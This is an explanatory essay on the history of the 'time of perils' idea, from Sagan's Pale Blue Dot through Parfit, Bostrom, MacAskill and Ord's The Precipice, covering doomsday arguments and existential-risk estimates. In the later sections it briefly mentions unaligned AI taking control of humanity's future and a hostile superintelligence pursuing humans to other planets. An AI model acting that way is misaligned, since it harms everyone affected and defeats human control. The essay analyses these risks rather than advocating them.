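# The "time of perils": origins of the idea from Carl Sagan to Toby Ord's The Precipice

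## What did Carl Sagan mean by the "time of perils"?

The "time of perils" is a name for the present period of human history. The claim is that humanity has recently gained the power to destroy itself, that the danger will last only a few centuries, and that a civilisation that survives it can reach lasting safety. The phrase comes from *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), in which the astronomer Carl Sagan argues for sending people to live on other worlds.

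Philosophers who discuss the claim today use terms that are newer than the book. An existential catastrophe is the permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is the clearest case, but a permanent collapse of civilisation or an inescapable dystopia would also count. An existential risk is a risk of such a catastrophe, and any number given for it is a probability over a stated period, such as the next hundred years. Natural risk comes from sources such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, while anthropogenic risk comes from human activity, with nuclear war as the standard example.

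The claim combines four statements, each of which needs its own evidence: the danger is new, it is high, it is brief, and it can end in safety. Nuclear weapons plainly make the danger new, but we can't infer the yearly chance of a catastrophe from the date of their invention, and a high yearly chance could persist for as long as people keep the weapons. Someone who accepts only that the danger is new and high should expect disaster sooner or later, because any hope of avoiding it depends on the danger being brief and ending in safety.

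### Six dangers and their dates

In chapter 21, "To the Sky!" (pages 302 to 312 of the 1997 paperback), Sagan defines "now" as the few centuries centred on the year in which the reader opens the book. He argues that these centuries are epochal because people have begun to leave the planet and because, for the first time, a species has become a danger to itself through its own voluntary actions (p. 304).

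Sagan gives six dated examples (pp. 304–305). Chemists invented CFCs, the gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, in the 1920s and 1930s. Nobody discovered that they attack the ozone layer until 1974, and a worldwide ban on making them was taking effect fifteen years later. Nuclear weapons date from 1945, but scientists did not understand the global consequences of a thermonuclear war until 1983. Sagan also estimated that year how many future lives extinction would prevent. People have burned fuel since prehistory but began to worry about the greenhouse effect only in the 1960s. Astronomers found the first asteroid in 1801. Proposals to move asteroids came in the 1980s, and people recognized soon afterwards that anyone who can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push one towards it. Biological warfare is centuries old but has only recently been combined with molecular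 biology. The last example is the extinction of other species, which Sagan thinks is happening on a scale unmatched since the dinosaurs died out at the end of the Cretaceous period.

The dates show how long a technology's dangers can go unnoticed. About forty-five years passed between the invention of CFCs and the discovery of the harm they do, and thirty-eight between the first atomic bomb and an understanding of what a full nuclear war would mean. If such delays are normal, some technologies now in use or under development probably carry dangers that nobody has noticed, and a few of those may be worse than anything on the list (p. 305).

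That is a fair induction, though from a handful of cases. The list is weaker evidence that the danger is high. Sagan attaches no probability to any of the six, and they differ greatly. A nuclear war or an engineered disease might conceivably kill everyone, but it is harder to believe that ozone loss would. By his own dates, governments had also had partial success with two of them, having agreed to stop making CFCs and, by 1992, begun dismantling large numbers of warheads.

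### A story about many worlds

Sagan uses the phrase in a passage about civilisations in general, which the philosopher Toby Ord later took as an epigraph. Sagan imagines a "familiar progression" that may have happened on many planets (pp. 305–306). Life forms slowly, creatures evolve, and some become intelligent, which helps them survive up to a point. They discover that nature has laws, and that knowledge of those laws can be used both to save and to take lives on an unprecedented scale. "In a flash", they invent things that can alter their world. Some civilisations decide which uses of their new powers to allow and which to forbid, and "safely pass through the time of perils", while the rest perish.

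It is less odd than it looks that an account of human prospects should begin with aliens. Sagan had long worked on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, and in that field the survival of civilisations was a term in an equation. The equation, which the astronomer Frank Drake devised, estimates N, the number of civilisations in the galaxy that now have radio astronomy:

N = N\* × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × f_L

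In *Cosmos* (1980), Sagan put rough values into the Drake equation. The galaxy has about 400 billion stars (N\*). A third of them have planets (f_p), with two planets suitable for life in each system (n_e). Life arises on a third of those planets (f_l), and one in a hundred planets with life produces intelligence and then a technical civilisation (f_i × f_c). The product so far is about a billion planets on which such a civilisation has arisen at some time.

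The number of civilisations that exist at any one time, N, then depends on f_L, the fraction of a planet's lifetime during which it has a technical civilisation. The Earth has had one for a few decades out of a few billion years, roughly one part in a hundred million. If this is typical, because civilisations destroy themselves almost at once and nothing replaces them, then N is a billion divided by a hundred million, which is 10. If instead 1 per cent survive what Sagan called "technological adolescence" and last about as long as their planets do, then f_L averages about one hundredth and N is 10 million. Sagan concluded that the main uncertainty in the estimate concerns economics, politics and human nature.

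The calculation assumes that a civilisation either dies within decades or survives for a time comparable to the lifetimes of stars. It leaves out a civilisation that lives under steady danger for ten thousand years and then fails. So Sagan had assumed that the dangerous period is brief well before he named it, and the 1 per cent is illustrative, not based on observation. The word "adolescence" carries the same assumption, since adolescence is a stage of known length that most people outlive, but nobody has observed a civilisation going through such a stage.

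In *The Quest for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, an article for the magazine *Cosmic Search*, Sagan argued that a single message from space would prove that a civilization can survive its technological adolescence, even before anyone decoded it, because the senders must have survived theirs. The message might also explain how. Searchers had by then examined fewer than 1,000 stars and heard nothing. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, borrowed the image of adolescence in January 2026 for *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on the risks of AI. It opens with a scene from the film of Sagan's novel *Contact*, in which an astronomer says she would ask the aliens how they survived their technological adolescence.

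### One chance in ten million

For Sagan, the time of perils is the period when the same technology lets a species both wipe itself out and travel to other planets, with both powers arriving within the same few centuries (p. 305). His clearest example is the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun, who dreamt of the Moon and built the first rocket able to reach the edge of space as a weapon for the Nazis (p. 303).

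Sagan then offers a number. Drop someone on the Earth at a random moment in its past or future, and the chance that they land in this critical period is less than 1 in 10 million (p. 305). He shows no working, but the figure is easy to rebuild from the age of the planet:

450 years ÷ 4,500,000,000 years = 1 in 10,000,000

If "a few centuries" means less than 450 years, the chance is therefore below 1 in 10 million. Including the roughly five billion years the Sun has left would about halve that chance.

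The number measures how rare the period is in the life of a planet. The chance that a human being would live in it is far larger, because humans have existed for only about 200,000 years, and 450 years is about one part in 440 of that. Sagan draws a practical conclusion from the rarity: "Our leverage on the future is high just now."

A one-in-ten-million moment is so rare that people who conclude they live in one also have some reason to wonder whether they are mistaken. J. Richard Gott, an astrophysicist at Princeton, had expressed that doubt as a formula in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993), and Sagan responds to it.

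Gott told the story behind the formula in *A grim reckoning* (1997), an article for *New Scientist*. In 1969 he visited the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old, and wondered how long it would stand. He had no special knowledge of East-West relations and no reason to think that his visit fell at a special point in the wall's life. So there was an even chance that he was seeing it in the middle half of its existence, when between a quarter and three quarters of its life had passed. In that case, its future would be between a third and three times as long as its past. He told a friend that, with 50 per cent probability, the wall would last between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It came down 20 years later.

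Let f be the fraction of a thing's lifetime that has already passed. If the moment of observation is not special, f is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so there is a 95 per cent chance that it lies between 1/40 and 39/40. The time remaining equals the time elapsed multiplied by (1 − f)/f, so there is the same chance that it lies between 1/39 and 39 times the thing's current age. For a species 200,000 years old, that range is about 5,100 to 7.8 million more years.

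Sagan reports an upper limit of 8 million years, which matches Gott's figure for the total lifetime of the species, but his lower limit of 12 years is much shorter than Gott's (p. 307). He does not explain the difference. The lower figure most likely comes from counting births instead of years. In *The Doomsday Argument*, a chapter of *Anthropic Bias* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom applies Gott's rule to about 60 billion past births and gets a minimum of 1.5 billion still to come. At the 1990s rate of around 140 million births a year, those would take about eleven years. Whether births or years are counted, there is a 1 in 40 chance that the end comes before the lower limit, and Sagan remarks that nobody would board an aeroplane at those odds.

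Sagan finds Gott's argument "strange, vaporish" because it derives a confident forecast from our age alone. He replies that we know more than our age (p. 308). For the first time, technology has reached what he calls the "precipice of self-destruction", and people could also escape destruction by living somewhere else. (Ord's 2020 book is titled *The Precipice*, but the shared image is not evidence that the title came from here.) New weapons make an early end more likely than Gott's rule implies, and spaceflight makes a very long future more likely. Sagan admits that he cannot tell which effect is larger. He writes that "the worst is worse, and the best better", and concludes only that the margin of error should widen at both ends.

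Gott's argument against people who think their own century is special also applies to the optimistic half of that sentence. If some discovery of our time did guarantee a billion-year future, almost everyone who ever lived would be born after it, and it would be a remarkable coincidence to live in the century of the discovery. Gott asks anyone tempted by the idea, "why am I not already one of its products?" The argument doesn't apply to the pessimistic half, because if a species dies young, there is no large later population to make its last generations look unusual.

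Bostrom sides with Sagan against Gott's formula. He points out that someone with explosives in the truck and a plan to blow up Stonehenge tonight should not estimate its future from its age. The formula could hold only where people lack other relevant information, and they have plenty about humanity's prospects. The physicist Carlton Caves independently raised the same objection in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000), though he allowed that Gott's idea contains "a grain of truth".

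Gott defended the rule by its record, reporting in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* (2007) that it had correctly bracketed the remaining time in office of 295 out of 313 world leaders. Yet the same paper shows that extra knowledge can narrow the range. For President Clinton in May 1993, the rule gave between 3 and 4,953 more days, while the constitution and the record of earlier presidents together gave between 226 and 2,796. Gott holds that no such record exists for intelligent species, so age is the best guide available. Sagan's list of dangers is not such a record either, but it is relevant information, and that is enough reason not to treat the formula's estimate as final.

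A more careful version of Gott's argument, due to the philosopher John Leslie, is harder to dismiss in this way because it lets people include everything they know. Bostrom illustrates it with two hypotheses, that either 200 billion or 200 trillion humans will ever live. Suppose that the evidence about weapons, rockets and so on gives the smaller total a probability of 5 per cent. Someone who is roughly the 60 billionth human is a thousand times more likely to have that exact birth rank if the smaller total is correct. Multiplying 0.05 by 1,000 gives odds of 50 to 0.95, which raises the probability of the smaller total to about 98 per cent. Sagan's reply changes the initial 5 per cent but not the multiplication. Bostrom thinks that Leslie's version ultimately fails too. It relies on the disputed premise that people may treat their own birth rank as a random draw from all the humans who will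 ever live, which Sagan does not discuss in *Pale Blue Dot*.

### Limits, settlements and the road back

Sagan sees restraint as part of what would end the danger. The civilisations that survive in his story "place limits" on themselves, and he wants people to act within decades or even years to keep the Earth habitable, with changes in government, industry, ethics, economics and religion (p. 309). He says this may be too difficult, because dangerous technologies may have spread too widely and leaders may care too much about the short term. But he leaves the outcome open, pointing out that people have made lasting social changes that nearly everyone had thought impossible.

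The other part is to settle other worlds. Asteroids and comets will sooner or later threaten every inhabited planet, so every civilisation that lasts must learn to live in space, however it handles its own weapons (p. 306). Self-sufficient communities on many worlds would protect the species because a disaster on one would probably leave the others untouched (p. 310). Sagan also argues that settlement would make humanity more diverse. People who grow up underground on an asteroid will have different habits and values from people on Mars, and life on Earth has often survived by splitting into small groups with different strengths. He thought settlement would be cheap enough that the spacefaring nations would not even need to double their space budgets. He also thought existing technology could put people on near-Earth asteroids and bases on Mars in less than a human lifetime (pp. 310–311),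 though thirty-two years later nobody has been to either.

Although Gott disagreed with Sagan, he also wanted humans to settle space, and he thought it more urgent. In 1993, when human spaceflight was 32 years old, his formula predicted that it would last between 10 months and 1,248 years more. He feared that people would lose the ability before they had used it to settle space. By 2007 he was urging the creation of a self-supporting colony on Mars within 45 years.

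In chapter 22, Sagan considers two ways of giving up dangerous technology (pp. 315–316). The first is a return to simple farming under strict controls on new knowledge, perhaps enforced by an authoritarian theocracy. He expects this to break down. Envy, ambition and the memory of medicine and comfort would keep pushing people to invent, and a ruling group powerful enough to stop them would abuse its power until they rebelled. The second is a return to hunting and gathering. The Earth could feed a few tens of millions of hunter-gatherers at most, so reducing the population to that level would take the catastrophe that the retreat was meant to prevent. Hardly anyone remembers the necessary skills, either. Even a successful retreat would leave people helpless when the next large comet or asteroid came. Sagan calls such alternatives "worse than cruel", because they would not work. The dangers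 and the remedies both come from science, and he describes them as "racing neck and neck" (p. 317).

Sagan's two proposals are in tension. If severe controls on knowledge breed abuse and revolt, then the limits a civilisation needs to survive the time of perils may also be hard to maintain. He does not address this directly, but he suggests that once a few settlements can sustain themselves, people on Earth "might also be able to relax their strictures" (p. 317). On that reading, the limits have to hold only until humanity no longer depends on one planet. This is the closest he comes in the book to explaining why the danger should be brief. It also means that any delay in establishing a self-sustaining colony prolongs the danger by the same amount.

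Even after people have settled Mars, asteroids and the moons of the outer planets, Sagan writes, "it still won't be entirely safe" (p. 319). The Sun may flare, the solar system may drift into an interstellar cloud, comets may fall in showers on several inhabited worlds at once, and a nearby star may explode. Eventually the Sun will swell and boil the oceans away, so the settlers' descendants will have to leave for other stars. Given enough time, even very improbable disasters happen, and Sagan's only answer is that he expects human powers to keep growing (pp. 325–326).

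That later list contains only natural dangers and omits the self-made ones that opened the argument. Yet Sagan expects the settlers to move comets and asteroids routinely (p. 321), and he grants that people in space would "hold the upper hand" in any serious dispute with the Earth (p. 318). This concession leaves room for later objections to settlement as a route to safety.

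## How did Parfit and Bostrom describe what is at stake?

The argument that almost everything depends on surviving the present danger is older than the phrase "time of perils". Sagan made it eleven years before *Pale Blue Dot*, soon after he and four colleagues calculated that smoke and dust from a nuclear war could darken and chill the whole planet. In *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, an article for *Foreign Affairs*, Sagan (1983) counted the people who would never be born as part of the loss from human extinction. He was responding to people who held that extinction would be only about ten times worse than a war that killed several hundred million (p. 275).

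He assumed a steady population, lives of about 100 years and a future of ten million years, which he took to be typical of a successful species. He did not state the population, but 5 billion, slightly more than were alive at the time, gives his total:

5 billion × (10,000,000 years ÷ 100 years) = 500 trillion people

That is a million times the toll of a war that kills 500 million people. Sagan also listed losses that a death toll doesn't measure, including culture, science and the significance of the lives of ancestors who had contributed to the future.

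Sagan's arithmetic is right, but he counts the whole ten million years as the benefit of avoiding one war. If another war would probably have caused human extinction a few centuries later, avoiding this one saves far fewer people. So the full figure depends on the danger being brief, which Sagan did not argue for in this passage.

### Parfit's three outcomes

In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) reached a similar conclusion, almost certainly independently of Sagan. He dated his acknowledgements 12 September 1983, the day before the text went to the printer, and Sagan's article mentions a conference that ended on 1 November.

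Parfit asks readers to compare three outcomes (pp. 453–454): peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each is worse than the one before. He thinks most people would say the larger difference is between peace and the first war, but he believes the difference between the two wars is "very much greater".

Parfit thinks the difference between a war that kills 99% of people and extinction is greater than the difference between peace and that war, though the war would kill 99 times as many people as the further step to extinction. His reason is the length of the future that extinction would cut off. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If that whole possible history were a day, he writes, what has happened so far would take up a fraction of a second.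 This is true even if we date civilisation back 10,000 years, which would take up about 0.86 seconds.

Parfit expected two groups with very different values to agree with him. Classical utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of happiness, would regret the happy lives that were never lived. The second group sees little value in the mere sum of happiness and cares about the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world. They would agree because the highest achievements in these areas probably lie ahead. Parfit had most hope for non-religious ethics, which he thought many people had studied systematically only since about 1960.

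The second group matters to the argument because the first relies on a disputed premise. Failing to create happy people is not obviously bad for anyone, and Parfit thought one could defensibly claim or deny that causing someone to exist can benefit that person. A reader who denies it can still regret the loss of everything that later scientists and artists would have done.

Both groups must also give weight to the distant future. Economists often discount later effects by a fixed percentage each year. Parfit notes that, at a rate of 5 per cent, one death next year would outweigh a billion deaths in 500 years (p. 357). Under that rule, the difference between the two wars would be little more than the deaths of the last survivors. He rejects the rule, arguing that distance in time matters no more in itself than distance in space. Someone who carelessly shoots an arrow into a distant wood and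 wounds a stranger cannot use the distance as an excuse.

### The hinge of history

The three outcomes explain why extinction would be so bad, but not when it is most likely. If an asteroid had killed all Stone Age humans instead of 99 per cent of them, it would have destroyed the same future. Earlier in the same book, Parfit makes a separate claim about our own time. He holds that no part of ethics matters more than how we affect future generations, because "the next few centuries will be the most important in human history" (p. 351).

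Parfit (2011) later gave the idea its best-known name in the second volume of *On What Matters*, where he wrote, "We live during the hinge of history" (p. 616). He argued that the discoveries of the last two centuries have changed the world faster than ever before, and that people will soon have even greater powers to transform their surroundings, themselves and their successors. If they act wisely for the next few centuries, humanity will survive "its most dangerous and decisive period", and its descendants could spread through the galaxy.

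This is close to Sagan's time of perils, with the same few centuries of danger and the same way out. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2020) writes that he believes Sagan influenced Parfit, but he offers no evidence beyond the similarity. If Sagan did influence Parfit's 1984 claim, he must have done so through something earlier than *Pale Blue Dot*.

According to MacAskill, Parfit's published work asserts that the period is uniquely important without arguing for it. MacAskill found one argument for the claim, in a talk Parfit gave at the Oxford Union in 2015. Parfit said that human history might end soon in various ways, though probably not through nuclear war, and that the simplest is a really large asteroid. He argued that guarding against many of these dangers requires people to settle other planets. The situation will be less critical once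 they have spread out, he said, and "that's why this is the most dangerous period".

The asteroid is a poor example of why the present is more dangerous than the past, because asteroids have always threatened the Earth. MacAskill also puts the risk at only about one in a hundred million per year if humans do nothing to prevent it, or roughly three in a million over three centuries. Parfit's argument gives a reason to expect some risks to fall later, but he would have needed examples of risks created by humans to show that the risk is high now.

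Parfit also said in the talk that he thought it fairly likely that the observable universe contains no other intelligent beings, in which case only humanity could found a civilisation that fills the galaxy. Sagan had imagined many worlds going through the same trial and some of them surviving, but if Parfit is right, there is only one attempt.

### Bostrom's definition and rule

Nick Bostrom's papers widened the argument from extinction to other permanent losses. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002) sorted dangers by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. The worst are existential risks, which could annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Global disasters from which humanity could recover are not existential risks, however terrible. Bostrom's examples of these include a world war with conventional weapons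 and a Nazi-style empire that lasts for a decade.

The definition divides Sagan's six dangers into two groups. Nuclear war, engineered disease and asteroid impacts are on Bostrom's list of ways intelligent life might end. Ozone thinning, moderate global warming and threats to biodiversity count as endurable, although runaway warming is on the list.

Bostrom also dated the change to the middle of the twentieth century. Before then, he wrote, there were probably no significant existential risks apart from rare impacts by comets or asteroids. He regarded the first atomic bomb test as the first human-made existential risk, because there was some concern at the time that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. We now know that this was physically impossible, but Bostrom still counts the test because he measures risk by the knowledge available when people act. He considered the later build-up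 of nuclear arsenals a much greater risk, and he expected twenty-first-century technologies, such as molecular nanotechnology and superintelligent machines, to bring worse.

A year later, in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom asked whether people who want as many good lives as possible should hurry to settle space. Every year of delay wastes energy from stars that could have supported enormous numbers of people. But a settled future could last for billions of years, so even a delay of ten million years would lose less than 1 per cent of it. Bostrom concluded that, for a utilitarian, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. This is compatible with Sagan's view, since he wanted early settlements largely for safety, but it makes the case for haste depend on how much risk the settlements would remove.

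In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) turned the comparison into a rule he called maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He offered it as a rule of thumb for people who want to benefit humanity as a whole, and accepted that there are other moral aims. Maxipok differs from the better-known advice to choose the act with the best worst case. Since nobody can rule out extinction entirely, the worst case is always that humanity is about to end. Following that advice would therefore mean doing whatever is best if the end is near, which Bostrom said would be to start partying.

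The calculation behind the rule starts with Parfit's billion years. If a billion people at a time can live on the Earth for that long, with lives of about a century, there could be 10^16 future lives, twenty times Sagan's total. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point, or one part in 10^8, would save 10^8 lives in expectation. Settling space would make the total far larger. Like Sagan's, the calculation assumes that the whole future is secure once this catastrophe has been avoided. The philosopher David Thorstad later criticized that assumption.

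Bostrom described what a catastrophe would prevent in terms of technological maturity, the point at which a civilisation's productivity and control over nature are close to the highest feasible levels. Humanity might go extinct before reaching maturity or stagnate permanently below it. It might also reach maturity in a hopelessly flawed form, or reach it in good condition and be ruined afterwards. The last possibility matters for the time of perils because it means that reaching maturity would not guarantee safety.

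Parfit's comparison rests on the assumption that the surviving 1 per cent could rebuild civilisation. If they never could, the war that killed the other 99 per cent would itself be an existential catastrophe, since permanent stagnation includes a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. The gap between the two wars would then be much smaller. Bostrom expects that civilisation would eventually be rebuilt even after a complete collapse, and MacAskill gives some reasons for thinking so. Several peoples invented agriculture independently, and it took only thousands of years to get from farming to industry. Survivors would not necessarily lack fuel either, since one coal mine in the United States still holds more coal than the whole world burned between 1770 and 1830.

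### Is this the most influential time?

MacAskill identifies two views on which the present could be the most important time in history. On the time-of-perils view, it is a period of unusually high extinction risk. On the value lock-in view, which he associates mainly with Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, people are close to inventing a technology that would let whoever controls it preserve their values indefinitely. The usual candidate is an artificial intelligence far more capable than humans. One view could be true without the other, since a lasting regime could take control without threatening anyone's survival, and humanity could survive the dangers of its weapons without any one set of values becoming dominant.

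MacAskill asks whether people who want to improve the long-term future should spend their money now or invest it for their successors. At a real return of 5 per cent, a fund grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years, so spending now is better only if the present offers exceptional opportunities. He measures these opportunities by "influentialness", the expected good that someone can do at a given time by spending a unit of resources directly rather than investing it. He tests the claim that people alive today are among the very most influential of the astronomical number who will ever live.

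A time can be perilous without being influential in this sense. MacAskill imagines a hunter-gatherer who lived at a pivotal moment and could have changed the whole human future, but who had little influence because they had no way of knowing this. The most influential time also need not come at the start of a dangerous period. Suppose the risk of extinction is 5 per cent this century, 20 per cent in the next and negligible afterwards. Both centuries belong to the time of perils, but if people can do more about the larger risk once it is close, the next century is the better time to spend resources.

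MacAskill's case against the claim begins with base rates. Before looking at any evidence, he argues, people should treat themselves as a random draw from everyone who ever lives. If there will be a trillion trillion people, the chance of being among the million most influential is one in a million trillion. If there will be only a hundred trillion, the chance is one in a hundred million. Raising that to one in ten would take evidence that favours the claim by a factor of about ten million. A randomised trial that just reaches the usual threshold of statistical significance provides evidence with a factor of only about three, and Sagan, Bostrom and Ord offer informal arguments about events that have not happened.

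In reply to the objection that unlikely things happen all the time, MacAskill compares this claim to finding a pack of cards in perfect order. Any particular order of a shuffled pack is extremely improbable, but perfect order should make us suspect that nobody shuffled it. Similarly, this claim should make us suspect our own reasoning, because people notice the events around them more than those of other centuries, and campaigners against extinction have a motive to think the risk is high. He quotes Li Si, a statesman of ancient China, who urged his ruler to conquer the rival states because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages".

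MacAskill's other argument is inductive. An educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms, knew of almost no way to protect the distant future and accepted slavery as natural. They would have done better to leave money to us than to spend it on good works. MacAskill thinks the same is true, though less clearly, of people in 1920 and 1970. Knowledge and moral understanding have kept improving, so we should expect our successors to use resources better than we can. This creates a difficulty for Parfit, who hoped that ethics was only beginning, because if it is, later generations will know much better what to aim for.

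MacAskill grants that some facts support the opposite view. Humanity lives on one planet, which makes it easier to destroy, and a given sum is a larger share of the world's resources than it would be in a civilisation spread over many stars. People can also communicate with almost everyone else at once. He thinks these facts should raise our estimate considerably, but he doubts that settling space would remove much of the risk, since a hostile superintelligence could pursue people to another planet. Humanity may also stay mostly on Earth for thousands or tens of thousands of years, so the argument is not specific to our own lifetimes.

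MacAskill finds the speed of economic growth the strongest point against his view. If the world economy grew by just 2 per cent a year for 10,000 years, it would produce 10^19 times today's output for every atom in the galaxy. Growth must therefore slow, and a period in which people invent things unusually fast is a likely time for the decisive inventions to appear. MacAskill accepts that the people with the most influence could easily turn out to live in the next few millennia, but he sees no strong reason to think they are alive now. His disagreement with Parfit is smaller than it first seems, because Parfit spoke of the next few centuries, and MacAskill acknowledges that he is testing a bolder claim.

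### Mogensen's reply

In *The hinge of history hypothesis*, Andreas Mogensen (2022) objects that MacAskill's version of the claim differs from Parfit's, in which the period is a hinge because humanity's survival is in doubt. MacAskill's version includes the assumption that an astronomical number of people will live, so anyone who knew it to be true would have no reason to worry about extinction this century.

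The obvious repair, saying that the expected number of future people is astronomical, allows for a real chance of early extinction but changes the base rate. If N is the number of people, in millions, who are alive now or will live later, the prior chance of being among the million most influential is the average of 1/N over all possible futures. This can be vastly larger than 1 divided by the average of N. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the 7.7 billion people now alive are the last, and a 90 per cent chance of a trillion trillion more. The short future alone contributes 0.1 × 1/7,700, or 1 in 77,000, which is more than ten trillion times MacAskill's one in a million trillion.

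This defeats the argument as MacAskill stated it, but part of his doubt remains. Nearly all of the 1 in 77,000 probability comes from the case in which humanity is about to end, where being among the top million only means outranking most of one's contemporaries. If humanity survives, the prior is as small as MacAskill said. MacAskill attributes to Parfit the claim that if civilisation survives the next few centuries, people alive now will prove to have been among the most influential ever. Mogensen's correction does not make that claim any more probable.

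Mogensen also finds the inductive argument unclear, because it depends on a distinction between spending and investing that MacAskill does not draw consistently. For example, using one's time to recruit more altruists counts as investing, while changing a society's values for centuries seems to count as spending. Even if the distinction were clear, a rise in the good that people can do by spending would not show that they should wait, because the choice depends on how spending compares with investing now. If the value of both has risen equally through history, the trend gives no reason to prefer either.

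## Why does Toby Ord call our time "the Precipice"?

Ord (2020) opens the first chapter of *The Precipice* with Sagan's passage about planetary civilisations, then makes a similar case from human history, adding dates and probabilities. Ord, who studied under Parfit at Oxford, describes three transitions that each sped up the growth of human power (pp. 13–17). About 10,000 years ago, people in the Fertile Crescent began to farm. Farming cut the land needed to support each person by a factor of a hundred, so people could gather in cities and states. The largest foraging communities had perhaps hundreds of members, but Han China had sixty million people two thousand years ago. The Scientific Revolution, about 400 years ago, gave people a systematic way to test explanations and discard bad ones. The Industrial Revolution then gave them the energy stored in coal, and income began to grow faster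 than population. Before industrialisation, 95% of people lived on less than the equivalent of two dollars a day, compared with 10% when Ord wrote.

A fourth transition began in 1945 with the first atomic bomb. Ord chooses that date because he thinks the threat humanity posed to itself first exceeded the threats from nature then (p. 22). He calls this period "the Precipice", picturing humanity on a narrow path along a crumbling cliff.

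Even a low level of human-made risk could exceed natural risk. In the interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord points out that our species has survived about 2,000 centuries. If natural risk had been 1 per cent per century, the chance of surviving that long would have been 0.99^2000, or about two in a billion. Natural risk must therefore be far lower, and Ord puts it at about 1 in 10,000 per century.

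The Precipice differs from the Anthropocene, the proposed geological epoch in which humans dominate the environment (p. 33). Both might officially start with the first atomic test, though geologists would choose that date mainly for convenience. Geological epochs typically last millions of years, while Ord expects the Precipice to end within a few centuries.

### Power and wisdom

Ord blames the danger on a gap between humanity's power and its wisdom, and credits the idea to Sagan, who wrote that we have become "powerful without becoming commensurately wise" (p. 30). Ord uses "wisdom" to mean roughly the maturity, coordination and foresight needed to avoid mistakes from which humanity could never recover.

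His main example is the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962. An American warship was dropping depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. The submarine's captain had no radio contact and thought war might have started. He wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo, and the political officer agreed. On the other three submarines in the group, their agreement would have been enough to fire. But the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, happened to be on board and refused. American leaders didn't know that the Soviet forces in Cuba had more than 90 nuclear weapons for use against an invasion. President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war at between one in three and even, and Ord puts it at 10 to 50 per cent (p. 27).

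Ord stresses that this was not the chance of human extinction. He puts the existential risk for the whole twentieth century at about 1 in 100. By that estimate, if the crisis had at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a nuclear war, the war would have had at most a 1 in 10 chance of being an existential catastrophe.

The story illustrates poor foresight and coordination, but Ord offers no measure of wisdom. His chapter also describes moral progress, including wider recognition of the rights of women and minorities and less acceptance of violence. So his claim must be that wisdom has grown more slowly than power. He told Wiblin and colleagues that power has grown exponentially on many measures, while few people would say the same of wisdom or institutional ability.

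People could in principle narrow the gap by slowing technology down. Ord rejects giving technology up, because natural disasters would eventually destroy a humanity without it and because the best possible lives depend on it (p. 29). These are good reasons not to give it up permanently, but they are weak reasons not to delay it. Ord himself estimates the risk from nature over another century at only 1 in 10,000. He has granted that a unified world that could not become wiser might do well to slow down a little, but he thinks almost nobody wants to and that it would be very hard to arrange.

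### One chance in six

Ord's best guess for existential risk this century is about 1 in 6, the odds of Russian roulette (p. 31). Later in the book he breaks down the risk over the next hundred years (p. 167):

| Source of existential catastrophe | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
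| **Total natural risk** | **1 in 10,000** |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| "Naturally" arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unaligned artificial intelligence | 1 in 10 |
| Unforeseen anthropogenic risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other anthropogenic risks | 1 in 50 |
| **Total anthropogenic risk** | **1 in 6** |
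| **Total existential risk** | **1 in 6** |

These are Ord's personal judgements, informed by the science but not calculated from a record of past catastrophes. If the risks were independent, the rows would combine to about 18 per cent, slightly more than 1 in 6.

Nuclear weapons may have begun the Precipice, but nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage together add only about 0.3 percentage points to Ord's estimate of the total risk. Nearly all the rest comes from technologies that were still emerging in 2020 or that nobody had thought of.

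Ord explained to Wiblin and colleagues the two largest named risks. "Unaligned" AI means systems whose goals conflict with human interests. He gave a 50 per cent chance that people will create something more intelligent than humanity this century. He put the chance that humanity would then lose control of its future at 20 per cent, which makes the overall risk 1 in 10. He rates engineered pandemics far above natural ones because natural selection favours germs that spread, whether or not they kill, while a military programme or a murderous cult could design a germ to kill as many people as possible.

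### Why the danger cannot stay this high

If the risk stayed at 1 in 6 per century, the chance of surviving n centuries would be (5/6)^n, which is 40 per cent for five centuries, 16 per cent for ten and 1 per cent for twenty-five. Ord concludes that the period is unlikely to last more than a small number of centuries, because people will either reduce the risk to a sustainable level or destroy themselves (p. 31). This is not a reason to expect survival, since extinction would also end the period.

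The argument also works only if the risk is high. At 1 in 6 per century, the chance of survival falls below one half in the fourth century. At 1 per cent, Ord's estimate for the twentieth century, that takes 69 centuries, and Ord accepted in the interview that the period could then go on for a very long time. He warns that his figures are meant only to be of the right order of magnitude, as the forum essay *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* notes. But if the true risk were a tenth of his estimate, about 1 in 60 per century, humanity would have an even chance of surviving 41 centuries. So predicting that the period will last only "a few centuries" requires more accuracy than Ord claims.

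Separately, Ord thinks humanity will probably get through these risks, because human action creates them and can therefore address them (p. 30). People could address them together, but it doesn't follow that they will. In Ord's own account of the Cuban Missile Crisis, both leaders tried hard to avoid war and still nearly lost control of events.

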